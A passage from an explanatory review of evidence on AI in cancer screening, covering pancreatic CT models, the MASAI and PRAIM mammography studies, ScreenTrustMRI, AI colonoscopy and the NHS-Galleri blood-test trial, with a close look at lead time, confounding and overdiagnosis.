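The evidence is stronger for tumours that a radiologist could see but might overlook. Khan and colleagues describe PANDA, an AI that looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Its developers trained it on 3,208 patients and tested it on 6,239 from ten centres. It beat the average radiologist by 34.1% in sensitivity and 6.3% in specificity. Because it did better on both, a lower cut-off cannot explain its advantage.

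PANDA also marks the suspected location of the tumour, which gives doctors something to investigate. Its specificity was 99.9% on the past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, which means about 20 false alarms. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 90%, nearly half of all flags would be correct even if only 1 person in 1,000 had the disease.

The comparison with radiologists was somewhat artificial, since doctors normally use contrast dye when they suspect pancreatic cancer. The international PANORAMA study used scans with contrast. Its AI had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries, and raised fewer false alarms. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, a commentary on the study, suggests that AI could help radiologists catch tumours that they would otherwise recognise only in hindsight.

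PANDA and PANORAMA therefore support a more modest claim than REDMOD's, but one that doctors could act on sooner.

### Time before diagnosis and useful lead time

News reports said REDMOD found cancer a median of 475 days early, but the researchers' choice of scans largely determined this number. Of the 219 pre-diagnostic scans, 87 dated from 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 76 from 12 to 24 months and 56 from earlier. If the middle group was spread evenly over its year, the median for the whole collection was about 473 days, and an AI that flagged scans at random would have had almost the same result.

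Even an accurate interval between flag and diagnosis can exaggerate what the AI offers, because doctors often suspect a disease before they record it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, divide the interval into two parts:

$$t_E - t_{AI} = (t_R - t_{AI}) + (t_E - t_R)$$

Here $t_{AI}$ is when the AI issues its alert, $t_R$ is when clinicians recognise the problem, and $t_E$ is when the event, such as a diagnosis, enters the record. The AI can give doctors only the time in the first bracket. The second bracket is the delay between recognition and the recorded event, and it would exist without the AI.

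Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 1 pm and orders a blood test. An AI reads the order in the hospital's records and raises an alert at 2 pm. The patient meets the formal criteria at 8 pm. Measured against those criteria, the alert came six hours early, but it came an hour after the doctor had acted.

The AI in this example could predict sepsis perfectly without giving doctors any new information. A check for information from the future would find nothing wrong, because the order was already in the record when the AI read it.

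Researchers have looked for this problem in a sepsis alert made by Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems. Yang and colleagues report that an early version had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers included all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

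A newer version did much better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the test sites. This fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture. Neither comparison measures exactly how much the model's performance depends on doctors' judgement, because an earlier cutoff also changes which patients and predictions count, and doctors may suspect sepsis before they order anything. But an alert can lose all its value under this test or keep most of it, so developers need to run the test on each system.

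Health records can create the same problem in cancer prediction. *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* describes a model trained on the diagnosis codes of 6 million Danish patients. Its AUC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.88, but fell to 0.83 when the researchers left out codes from the last three months before diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating the symptoms that led to it.

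REDMOD analyzes only the pancreas on a scan, so it cannot use test orders to pick up on a doctor's suspicions. Doctors had also ordered the scans for reasons other than suspecting the disease. Most of REDMOD's 475-day lead probably falls before doctors recognized the disease, but they could not necessarily have used all of that time.

Suppose a woman has a CT scan in January 2024, her doctor suspects cancer in March 2025 when she develops jaundice, and a biopsy confirms it in May 2025. If REDMOD flagged the first scan, the flag would come 16 months before diagnosis and 14 months before her doctor suspected cancer. If the flag led to an endoscopic ultrasound that found the tumour in February 2024, doctors would recognise the cancer 13 months earlier, but only two months earlier if nothing was visible until a follow-up scan in January 2025.

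The Mayo Clinic's next study, AI-PACED, could measure how often each of these happens. The clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes a plan to enrol people with newly diagnosed diabetes and high risk scores, take repeated CT scans, analyse them with AI, and store biological samples. The researchers will record cancers found, false alarms and clinical outcomes. The study would be the first to test REDMOD at a realistic prevalence, and the repeated scans could show how long after a flag a tumour becomes visible.

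To show that the flags help patients, the researchers would also need a comparable group whose doctors do not see the flags. If 1 in 100 participants develops pancreatic cancer, the study would need about 6,300 people to produce 63 cases, the number in REDMOD's test set.

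## Studies in working screening programmes: what extra detections amount to

American clinics widely adopted software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms in the early 2000s, hoping it would catch cancers radiologists overlooked. It was called computer-aided detection. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied it in ordinary American practice, and neither group found that it improved accuracy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software produced many false marks and that accuracy got worse on some measures.

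Suppose the software puts two false marks on every mammogram, and 5 in 1,000 women have cancer. A radiologist then sees 400 false marks for every cancer. If she dismisses 99% of them, the other 1% still lead her to recall about 20 healthy women per 1,000 for further tests. She may also get used to ignoring the marks, including the correct ones.

Earlier detection software could have excellent sensitivity when tested alone and still not help a radiologist. Modern AI learns directly from images and is much more accurate, but researchers still have to measure what radiologists find when using it.

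### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 463,094 women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as is normal in Germany.

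The AI came from Vara, a company whose staff co-wrote the paper. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also raised an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious.

With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But these figures are adjusted, and the raw detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it.

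The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had a better zoom function and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. The AI group therefore had more than its share of easy mammograms. This is called confounding, because the groups differed in something besides the AI that also affected how many cancers there were to find.

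The AI had analysed the control group's mammograms too, without showing anyone the results, so we can use the paper's counts to compare like with like:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |

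Among the mammograms not tagged normal, radiologists in the AI group found 25% more cancers. If both groups had contained the same proportion of normal tags as the whole study, their overall detection rates would have been about 6.9 and 5.6, a gap of 23%.

The radiologists may also have differed, since those who liked the AI might have been better at finding cancer even without it. Eisemann and colleagues therefore estimated each mammogram's propensity score, the probability that its particular readers would use the AI on a mammogram with that tag. They then weighted each mammogram in the AI group by its probability of being in the control group, and each control mammogram by its probability of being in the AI group.

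Suppose two radiologists use the AI on 90 of every 100 mammograms. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so the mammograms read with the AI and those read without it each have a total weight of 9. If they used the AI on 50 of every 100, each group would have a total weight of 25. If they always used it, their mammograms would get no weight, because there would be none read without the AI for comparison.

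The researchers changed to this method after learning how radiologists were using the software. They chose it because it was the only method they tried on simulated data that removed the bias and still had enough statistical power. They also checked it by estimating the effect of a placebo intervention, whose true effect was zero, and got 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

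Weighting cannot correct for factors that nobody recorded. If radiologists tended to use the AI on quiet days, when they also read more carefully, the AI would get credit for the extra care. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect this kind of problem across the field, because detection rose by an average of 22% in five non-randomised studies, compared with 13% in three randomised or paired studies. But detection rose by 29% in the one randomised trial among those three, so confounding is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

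PRAIM also provides some direct evidence that AI can find cancers that an expert has missed. The alerts led radiologists to change their minds about 1,077 women's mammograms, and 204 of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

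About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Some DCIS becomes invasive by spreading into the surrounding tissue, and some never does. Detections of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which could have been due to chance. Radiologists with the AI found fewer of the highest-grade invasive cancers, 0.6 per 1,000 women compared with 0.8. The paper has no data on cancers that appeared later, which the researchers would need to count to learn whether the extra detections mattered.

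### MASAI: a randomised comparison

The Swedish trial MASAI avoids the problem of radiologists' choices because a computer randomly assigned each mammogram to one of two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

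The trial randomised 105,934 women, of whom the researchers excluded 19 from the analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same, so a lower cut-off cannot explain the extra cancers.

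The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so it does not show how well the AI would do alone. Radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose mammogram the AI placed in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the women in that 1%.

### What a "12% reduction" means

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The widely reported 12% reduction comes from the ratio of the two rates, 0.88.

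MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, here 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end was below 1.20, which makes it unlikely that AI support raises the rate of interval cancers by as much as 20%. This result is useful because it suggests that screening with AI support works about as well with nearly half the labour.

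The same interval does not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, since it is compatible with 35% fewer and with 18% more. If the AI had no effect on them, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

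*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the 12% reduction in later breast cancer diagnoses was not statistically significant, but many reports treated it as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces diagnoses by 12% in the following years. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement.

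If the true rates were exactly those observed, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1.18 million women, is eleven times the size of MASAI and larger than Britain's planned EDITH trial of about 700,000.

Even a perfect reader could not prevent all interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They saw nothing in 41% of cases, even knowing that cancer had followed, and found a clear miss or a significant sign in only 39%. Those scans were three-dimensional, but if 39% also applied in MASAI, about 36 of the control group's 93 interval cancers could reasonably have been caught.

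### The 65 cancers left over

Randomisation should give two groups of this size roughly the same number of cancers, so we can count the cancers in each group by where they appeared.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Found between screens | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen, the AI group would have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, which leaves 65 more diagnoses overall. With standard reading, some of these cancers may have been found at a later screen or caused symptoms later. Others may be overdiagnoses. The AI group may also have contained more women with cancer by chance. Allowing only for chance variation, the 95% interval for the difference of 65 is roughly 10 to 120.

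The gap between the 76 additional cancers detected and the 11 interval cancers prevented is not in itself evidence of overdiagnosis. If all 76 would eventually have caused symptoms, with an average lead time of four years, then under the exponential model used to correct survival figures, 39% of them, or about 30, would have done so within two years. If all 76 were harmless, none would have. The 95% interval for the number of interval cancers prevented runs from −15 to 37, which includes both 0 and 30, so the data are consistent with either case.

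Gommers and colleagues also report that AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it looks like stronger evidence of benefit than the interval cancers provide. But the researchers could count only the cancers that somebody diagnosed, so they calculated sensitivity as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S}{S + I}$$

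where $S$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ is the number of interval cancers. This gives 338/420 for the AI group and 262/355 for the control group.

An overdiagnosed cancer adds one to both the top and the bottom of this fraction, which moves it closer to 100%. Suppose all 76 additional cancers were harmless and the AI prevented no interval cancers. Its sensitivity would be 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the reported improvement would remain, although no woman would have benefited.

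If all 65 unexplained cancers were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would give the AI group a sensitivity of 273/355, or 76.9%. The improvement would then be about 3 percentage points instead of nearly 7.

### Were the extra cancers dangerous?

Most of the extra cancers were invasive (53 of 76, with the other 23 in situ), which is the usual reply to concerns about overdiagnosis. The European panel argues that finding small, invasive cancers that have not reached the lymph nodes suggests real benefit instead of overdiagnosis. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually be small and confined to the breast too.

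Grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, is more informative. Hernström and colleagues report 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade with AI support and 67 without it. The lowest grade therefore accounts for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers, while the highest grade accounts for only 6. Low-grade cancers generally grow slowly, so they are more likely to be overdiagnosed.

The in situ cancers are more reassuring in this respect. The AI-supported group had no more of the lowest-grade DCIS than the control group, and 12 of the additional cases were the highest grade, which is the most likely to become invasive. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a modelling study, estimates that about 20% of the DCIS found by screening every two years is overdiagnosed. That would be about 5 of the 23 additional in situ cancers, or more if those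 found only with AI support are less dangerous than average.

Low-grade cancers made up 62% of the extra invasive cancers found in the trial's AI group. When the first results came out in 2023, an expert told the UK's Science Media Centre that a similar mix of grades and subtypes in both groups would reduce fears of overdiagnosis. The overall mix was fairly similar, with low-grade cancers making up 37% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 31% in the control group, but these figures include the many cancers that both methods would find.

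The best evidence of benefit comes from the cancers with the worst outlook. Doctors divide invasive breast cancers into molecular subtypes, of which luminal A usually has the best prognosis. Combining the two papers' figures for the other, more aggressive subtypes gives a different picture for each kind of cancer:

| | At screening (AI / standard) | Between screens (AI / standard) | Total (AI / standard) |
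|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |
| Luminal A or unclassified | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |

The two groups had nearly the same total number of cancers of aggressive subtypes. The AI group had 21 more of these found at screening and 16 fewer found between screens, as we would expect if radiologists with the AI were catching dangerous cancers before they caused symptoms. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm, 38 compared with 48.

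These differences are still small enough that they could have arisen by chance. For the aggressive subtypes, the ratio of interval cancers is 0.73, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present the comparisons only as descriptive.

Nearly all of the 65 leftover cancers are in the other two rows, where AI support increased detections but did not reduce interval cancers. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes the same pattern. Slow-growing cancers with a long lead time would produce this pattern, and so would overdiagnosis.

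### What the next screen could show

Suppose the women in both groups return after two years, and two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. If the 65 leftover cancers were found early, the control group should still have about 65 similar undetected cancers, and its total will catch up with the AI group's as radiologists find them. If the 65 were harmless lesions that standard reading would never pick up, the AI group will still have 65 more diagnoses.

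The AI group's excess would also remain if it were due to chance, but another trial would be unlikely to repeat it.

This test works only if radiologists read the control group's second mammograms without AI. Otherwise they would probably find the control group's harmless lesions too, the totals would even out, and overdiagnosis would look like early detection. Keeping AI out of the control group may be difficult because many Swedish regions have already begun to use it, according to Lund University.

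Even if the control group catches up in the number of cancers found, its women may have been no worse off for being diagnosed later. Suppose a radiologist using AI finds a slow-growing cancer in a woman of 72, and standard reading would have found it when she was 74. The totals will even out, but if she would have died of a stroke at 80, before the cancer caused symptoms, both methods overdiagnose her, and the AI only does so two years sooner.

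The number of large tumours at the second screen would be a better guide, because a woman benefits from early detection only if her cancer would otherwise have become more dangerous. *AI for reading screening mammograms* recommends judging AI by large or advanced cancers and interval cancers, over at least two screening rounds and the two years that follow. In MASAI's only round so far, radiologists found 44 tumours larger than 2 cm with AI support and 48 without it. Those tumours had already grown large before the trial could have caught them earlier, so the similar counts are not evidence against the AI.

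### ScreenTrustMRI: checking the women whom AI flags

Even the best reader may be unable to see a tumour on a mammogram, so researchers in Stockholm used AI to choose women for MRI, a more sensitive test. Their AI, AISmartDensity, estimates the risk that a mammogram has failed to reveal a cancer. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that it scored 59,810 women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal and placed 4,555 of them (7.6%) at high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined a randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which they had an equal chance of being offered MRI or receiving ordinary screening alone.

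CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* reports that, in the first results from 2024, the MRI scans found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans. An earlier trial, DENSE, which chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. The two trials studied different women, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much better the AI was at choosing women for MRI.

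The researchers checked the AI's flags with MRI and biopsy, so these results do not depend on another opinion about the same image. About one in 16 of the MRI scans revealed a cancer. The AI may have recognised breasts in which a tumour was likely to develop or be hard to see, rather than detecting the tumours themselves.

The trial's main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted delayed detections, which they defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 delayed detections per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 with it.

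If the groups were about equal in size, those rates correspond to roughly 17 and 3 women. A split this uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time if MRI made no difference, so the effect is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because with so few cases the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

This outcome is harder to inflate than sensitivity, because finding a small, harmless lesion does not reduce the number of women whose cancers appear late. Hall also reports 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the improvement was in cancers that appeared between screens.

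But here too, prevented interval cancers account for only some of the detections. MRI found about 64 cancers per 1,000 scans and prevented about 19 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Of the other 45 or so, some would have been large or in the lymph nodes by the next mammogram, some would still have been small when that mammogram found them, and some might never have caused symptoms. To work out how many were extra, researchers would need the total number of cancers in each group, including the small ones found at later mammograms.

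The trial randomised women to MRI, not to the AI, so it shows that MRI helped the women this AI selected. It does not show how many would have benefited if doctors had selected them in another way. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 delayed detections per 1,000 women the AI classed as low-risk, about one-ninth of the rate among high-risk women without MRI. The score therefore separates women by risk, and MRI could have prevented few delayed detections in the low-risk group.

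The researchers say they need longer follow-up to learn whether MRI reduces deaths. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes another study, in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers.

### Small polyps in the colon

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, although most never do. AI can watch the video and highlight possible growths as they come into view. Researchers usually judge the AI by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

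*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials. In Repici and colleagues' trial of 685 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In Wang and colleagues' trial of 1,058 patients, AI raised the rate from 20.3% to 29.1%.

Small adenomas accounted for most of the gain in Repici's trial. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to contain cancer or soon become cancerous. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed colorectal cancer or died of it.

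Health services use the adenoma detection rate as a measure of quality because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop cancer after a colonoscopy. But raising the rate with AI may not prevent as many cancers. Doctors with high rates may inspect the colon slowly and thoroughly, and so also find the large, flat growths that are most dangerous. Software whose extra detections are mainly tiny adenomas could raise a hurried doctor's rate to the same level without protecting patients as well.

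Unnecessary detections also cause different harm in colonoscopy than in breast screening. The doctor can remove a small adenoma within minutes, during a procedure the patient is already having. But guidelines often set the date of the next colonoscopy by the number and size of the adenomas found, so a patient with several harmless ones may have to return years earlier.

Guideline panels that considered this evidence in 2025 reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software, while a panel writing in *The BMJ* weakly recommended against routine use. Neither panel disputed that the software increased adenoma detection. They had to weigh an uncertain and probably small reduction in cancer against more follow-up colonoscopies, and people can reasonably disagree about how many extra procedures are worth doing to prevent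 one cancer.

AI may also change how well doctors perform without it. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something else may have caused the fall. But if doctors do lose skill, a later comparison of colonoscopies with and without AI will exaggerate what the AI adds, because some of the extra adenomas will be ones the doctors used to find without it.

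## Randomised trials that count late-stage cancers, deaths and strokes

MASAI and the colonoscopy trials mainly counted what doctors found. To learn whether anyone is better off, researchers have to count outcomes that harm people, such as late-stage cancers, strokes or deaths. They have to count these among everyone they randomised, including the many who never receive a diagnosis.

Suppose researchers follow two randomised groups of smokers for ten years and compare the share of each whole group who die of lung cancer. Lead time cannot distort this comparison, because follow-up starts at randomisation, not diagnosis. Length bias disappears because randomisation gives both groups the same mix of fast and slow tumours, apart from chance, and the comparison includes every tumour, however doctors found it. An overdiagnosed person adds to the number of patients, but not to the number of deaths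 or people randomised.

The screening group has to include people who refused the test, because those who accept tend to be healthier, and counting only them would make the test look better than it is. Including the refusers makes the measured effect smaller. If a test prevents 30% of deaths among those who take it, but only 60% of the group takes it, deaths in the whole group will fall by about 18%.

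Researchers also disagree about which deaths to count. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* points out that cancer treatment can kill, for instance when chemotherapy damages the heart, and that a count of cancer deaths may miss these deaths. Counting all deaths would include them, but a single cancer causes such a small share of all deaths that a real benefit would be hard to see. If lung cancer causes 5% of deaths in a group, preventing a fifth of lung cancer deaths lowers total deaths by only 1%. The review suggests that total deaths may be a more practical measure for a test that looks for many cancers at once.

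Either way, a trial needs a lot of deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of deaths in both groups together must be about

$$D = \frac{7.84}{q(1-q)(\ln R)^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of participants in the screening group and $R$ is the death rate with screening divided by the rate without it. With groups of equal size, a 20% reduction requires about 630 deaths, and a 10% reduction about 2,800. If 1% of participants die of the cancer during the trial, that means 63,000 people in the first case and 280,000 in the second. Late-stage cancers are more common than deaths and appear sooner, which makes them an attractive substitute.

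### A blood test for many cancers

Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active, and cancer changes the pattern of these tags. Galleri, a test made by the American company GRAIL, uses a machine-learned classifier to identify patterns in a blood sample that suggest cancer and to predict where in the body the cancer started. Nobody can read these patterns by eye, so there is no expert to compare the test with.

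The NHS-Galleri trial randomised about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Both groups gave blood at the start and again after one and two years, but the laboratory ran the Galleri test on only one group's samples. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that GRAIL paid for the trial and an independent academic group conducted it. More than 88% of participants came back for the third sample, so refusals probably diluted the effect very little.

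The test rarely flagged people without cancer, but it missed most of the cancers diagnosed within a year. Nitzan Rosenfeld, director of the Barts Cancer Institute in London, gives the figures in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*. Specificity was 99.55%, and the positive predictive value was 52%, which is very high for a screening test. The test detected only 30.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood sample. It detected 54.7% among 12 types of cancer that the researchers had chosen in advance because they often grow quickly and are found late.

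The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives the number of cancers in each group, from which we can work out how many doctors found without screening:

| | Galleri plus usual screening | Usual screening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

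GRAIL's announcement of an official review, *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), states that the test found roughly four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone. In this trial, the fourfold increase applies only to cancers found by screening, while the total number of people diagnosed with cancer rose by 7%.

The table is nevertheless encouraging about overdiagnosis. Of the 883 additional cancers found by screening, 646 (73%) were offset by fewer diagnoses in other ways, so most would have been diagnosed within about three and a half years anyway. The remaining 237 may be overdiagnosed, or they may be cancers that had not yet caused symptoms in the other group when counting stopped. Allowing for chance, this excess could be between about 70 and 400. In MASAI, 11 of 76 additional cancers were offset, although over a shorter period.

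The researchers had hoped to reduce cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV by 20% among the 12 chosen types. Stage III cancer has usually spread only nearby, while stage IV cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. *Gilberto Lopes*, a commentary by the American oncologist of that name, reports 706 of these late-stage diagnoses with Galleri and 688 without it. LabMedica's *MCED Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses in NHS Trial* (2026) reports a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The trial therefore failed on its primary endpoint, and a reduction of more than about 8% is unlikely.

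Stage IV cancers alone fell by 14%. The NHS-Galleri investigators report that the reduction among the 12 types was 9% after the first blood test, 22% after the second and 26% after the third. Stage I and II cancers rose by 16%.

### How stage III can rise while stage IV falls

A fall in stage IV with no fall in the combined total means that stage III must have risen. Suppose that, without the blood test, doctors would diagnose 100 cancers at stage III and 100 at stage IV during the trial. The test then changes three things:

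- It catches 20 of the future stage IV cancers while they are still at stage III.
- It catches 10 of the future stage III cancers at stage I or II.
- It finds 10 stage III cancers that would otherwise have come to light only after the trial ended.

Stage IV cancers fall to 80, and stage III cancers rise to 100 + 20 − 10 + 10 = 120. The total is still 200, so the trial fails on its primary endpoint, although 30 people learned of their cancer at a less advanced stage.

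In general, the change in the combined total is $d - b$, where $b$ is the number of late-stage cancers that the test moves to stage I or II and $d$ is the number of late-stage cancers brought forward from after the end of the trial. Moving cancers from stage IV to stage III does not change the total. A test could therefore lower the total only by finding many cancers at stage I or II, and Rosenfeld notes that earlier studies had already shown Galleri to be less sensitive at those stages.

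The number of diagnoses brought forward should be largest at the first blood test, because that test can find cancers that have built up undiagnosed over years. The extra stage III cancers did appear mainly in that round. As follow-up continues, the other group's cancers are diagnosed too, and $d$ shrinks. The investigators plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, which should reduce this problem.

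Less favourable explanations could also account for the rise in stage III cancers. Lopes mentions delays between a positive blood test and a diagnosis, during which a stage II cancer could become stage III. People with a positive test may also have had more thorough scans, which can raise the recorded stage by revealing spread that an ordinary examination would miss. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare screening rounds and cancer types, and check how long each diagnosis took.

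Even a real shift from stage IV to stage III diagnoses helps patients much more with some cancers than with others. Surgery and chemotherapy cure many people with stage III bowel cancer, but stage III pancreatic cancer is usually inoperable.

### Disagreement about the result

Charles Swanton, one of the trial's two leaders, considers the fall in stage IV cancers clinically meaningful because patients diagnosed earlier generally do much better. Lopes also sees the growing reduction from round to round as a sign of a real effect. He puts more weight on a fall in cancers diagnosed as emergencies, which The ASCO Post reports as 20% across all cancer types. Cancers that send people to hospital as emergencies are rarely harmless, so overdiagnosis cannot explain the fall.

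Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London is more sceptical. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings*, he argues that favourable secondary results can suggest hypotheses but cannot prove a benefit when the main result is negative. A trial that measures many outcomes is likely to produce some favourable results by chance, and naming a primary endpoint in advance prevents researchers from choosing the best of them afterwards. When the full results came out, Houlston added that several confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect, and he called the investigators' explanation of the stage III increase speculative.

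Levin-Scherz reports that even the overall 14% fall in stage IV cancers was not statistically significant. He also quotes an unambiguous "no" from an editorial, published with the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were more favourable. AP's *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel endorsed the test in September 2026 but warned that it was far from clear how well it works. GRAIL reports that the votes were unanimous on safety, six to four on effectiveness, and seven to two, with one abstention, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice.

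The trial also tests the models used to predict what screening will achieve. epocrates' *Multi-cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes, study finds* describes a model in which annual testing cut late-stage diagnoses by 49% and deaths within five years by 21%. In *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues used an independent model of a trial like NHS-Galleri and predicted only 6% to 23% fewer late-stage cancers over three years and 6% to 9% fewer cancer deaths over five. Only the bottom of their range for late-stage cancers is compatible with the trial's result. The 49% figure is for a continuing programme rather than three rounds of testing, but it is still far above that result.

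The researchers plan to look at deaths in a few years, but the first mortality results could easily be compatible with both a useful benefit and none. If the true reduction in cancer deaths is 9%, the formula above requires about 3,500 deaths, half the number of people diagnosed in both groups so far. A 6% reduction would require about 8,200, more than the total number diagnosed.

### Ovarian cancer: an earlier stage but no fewer deaths

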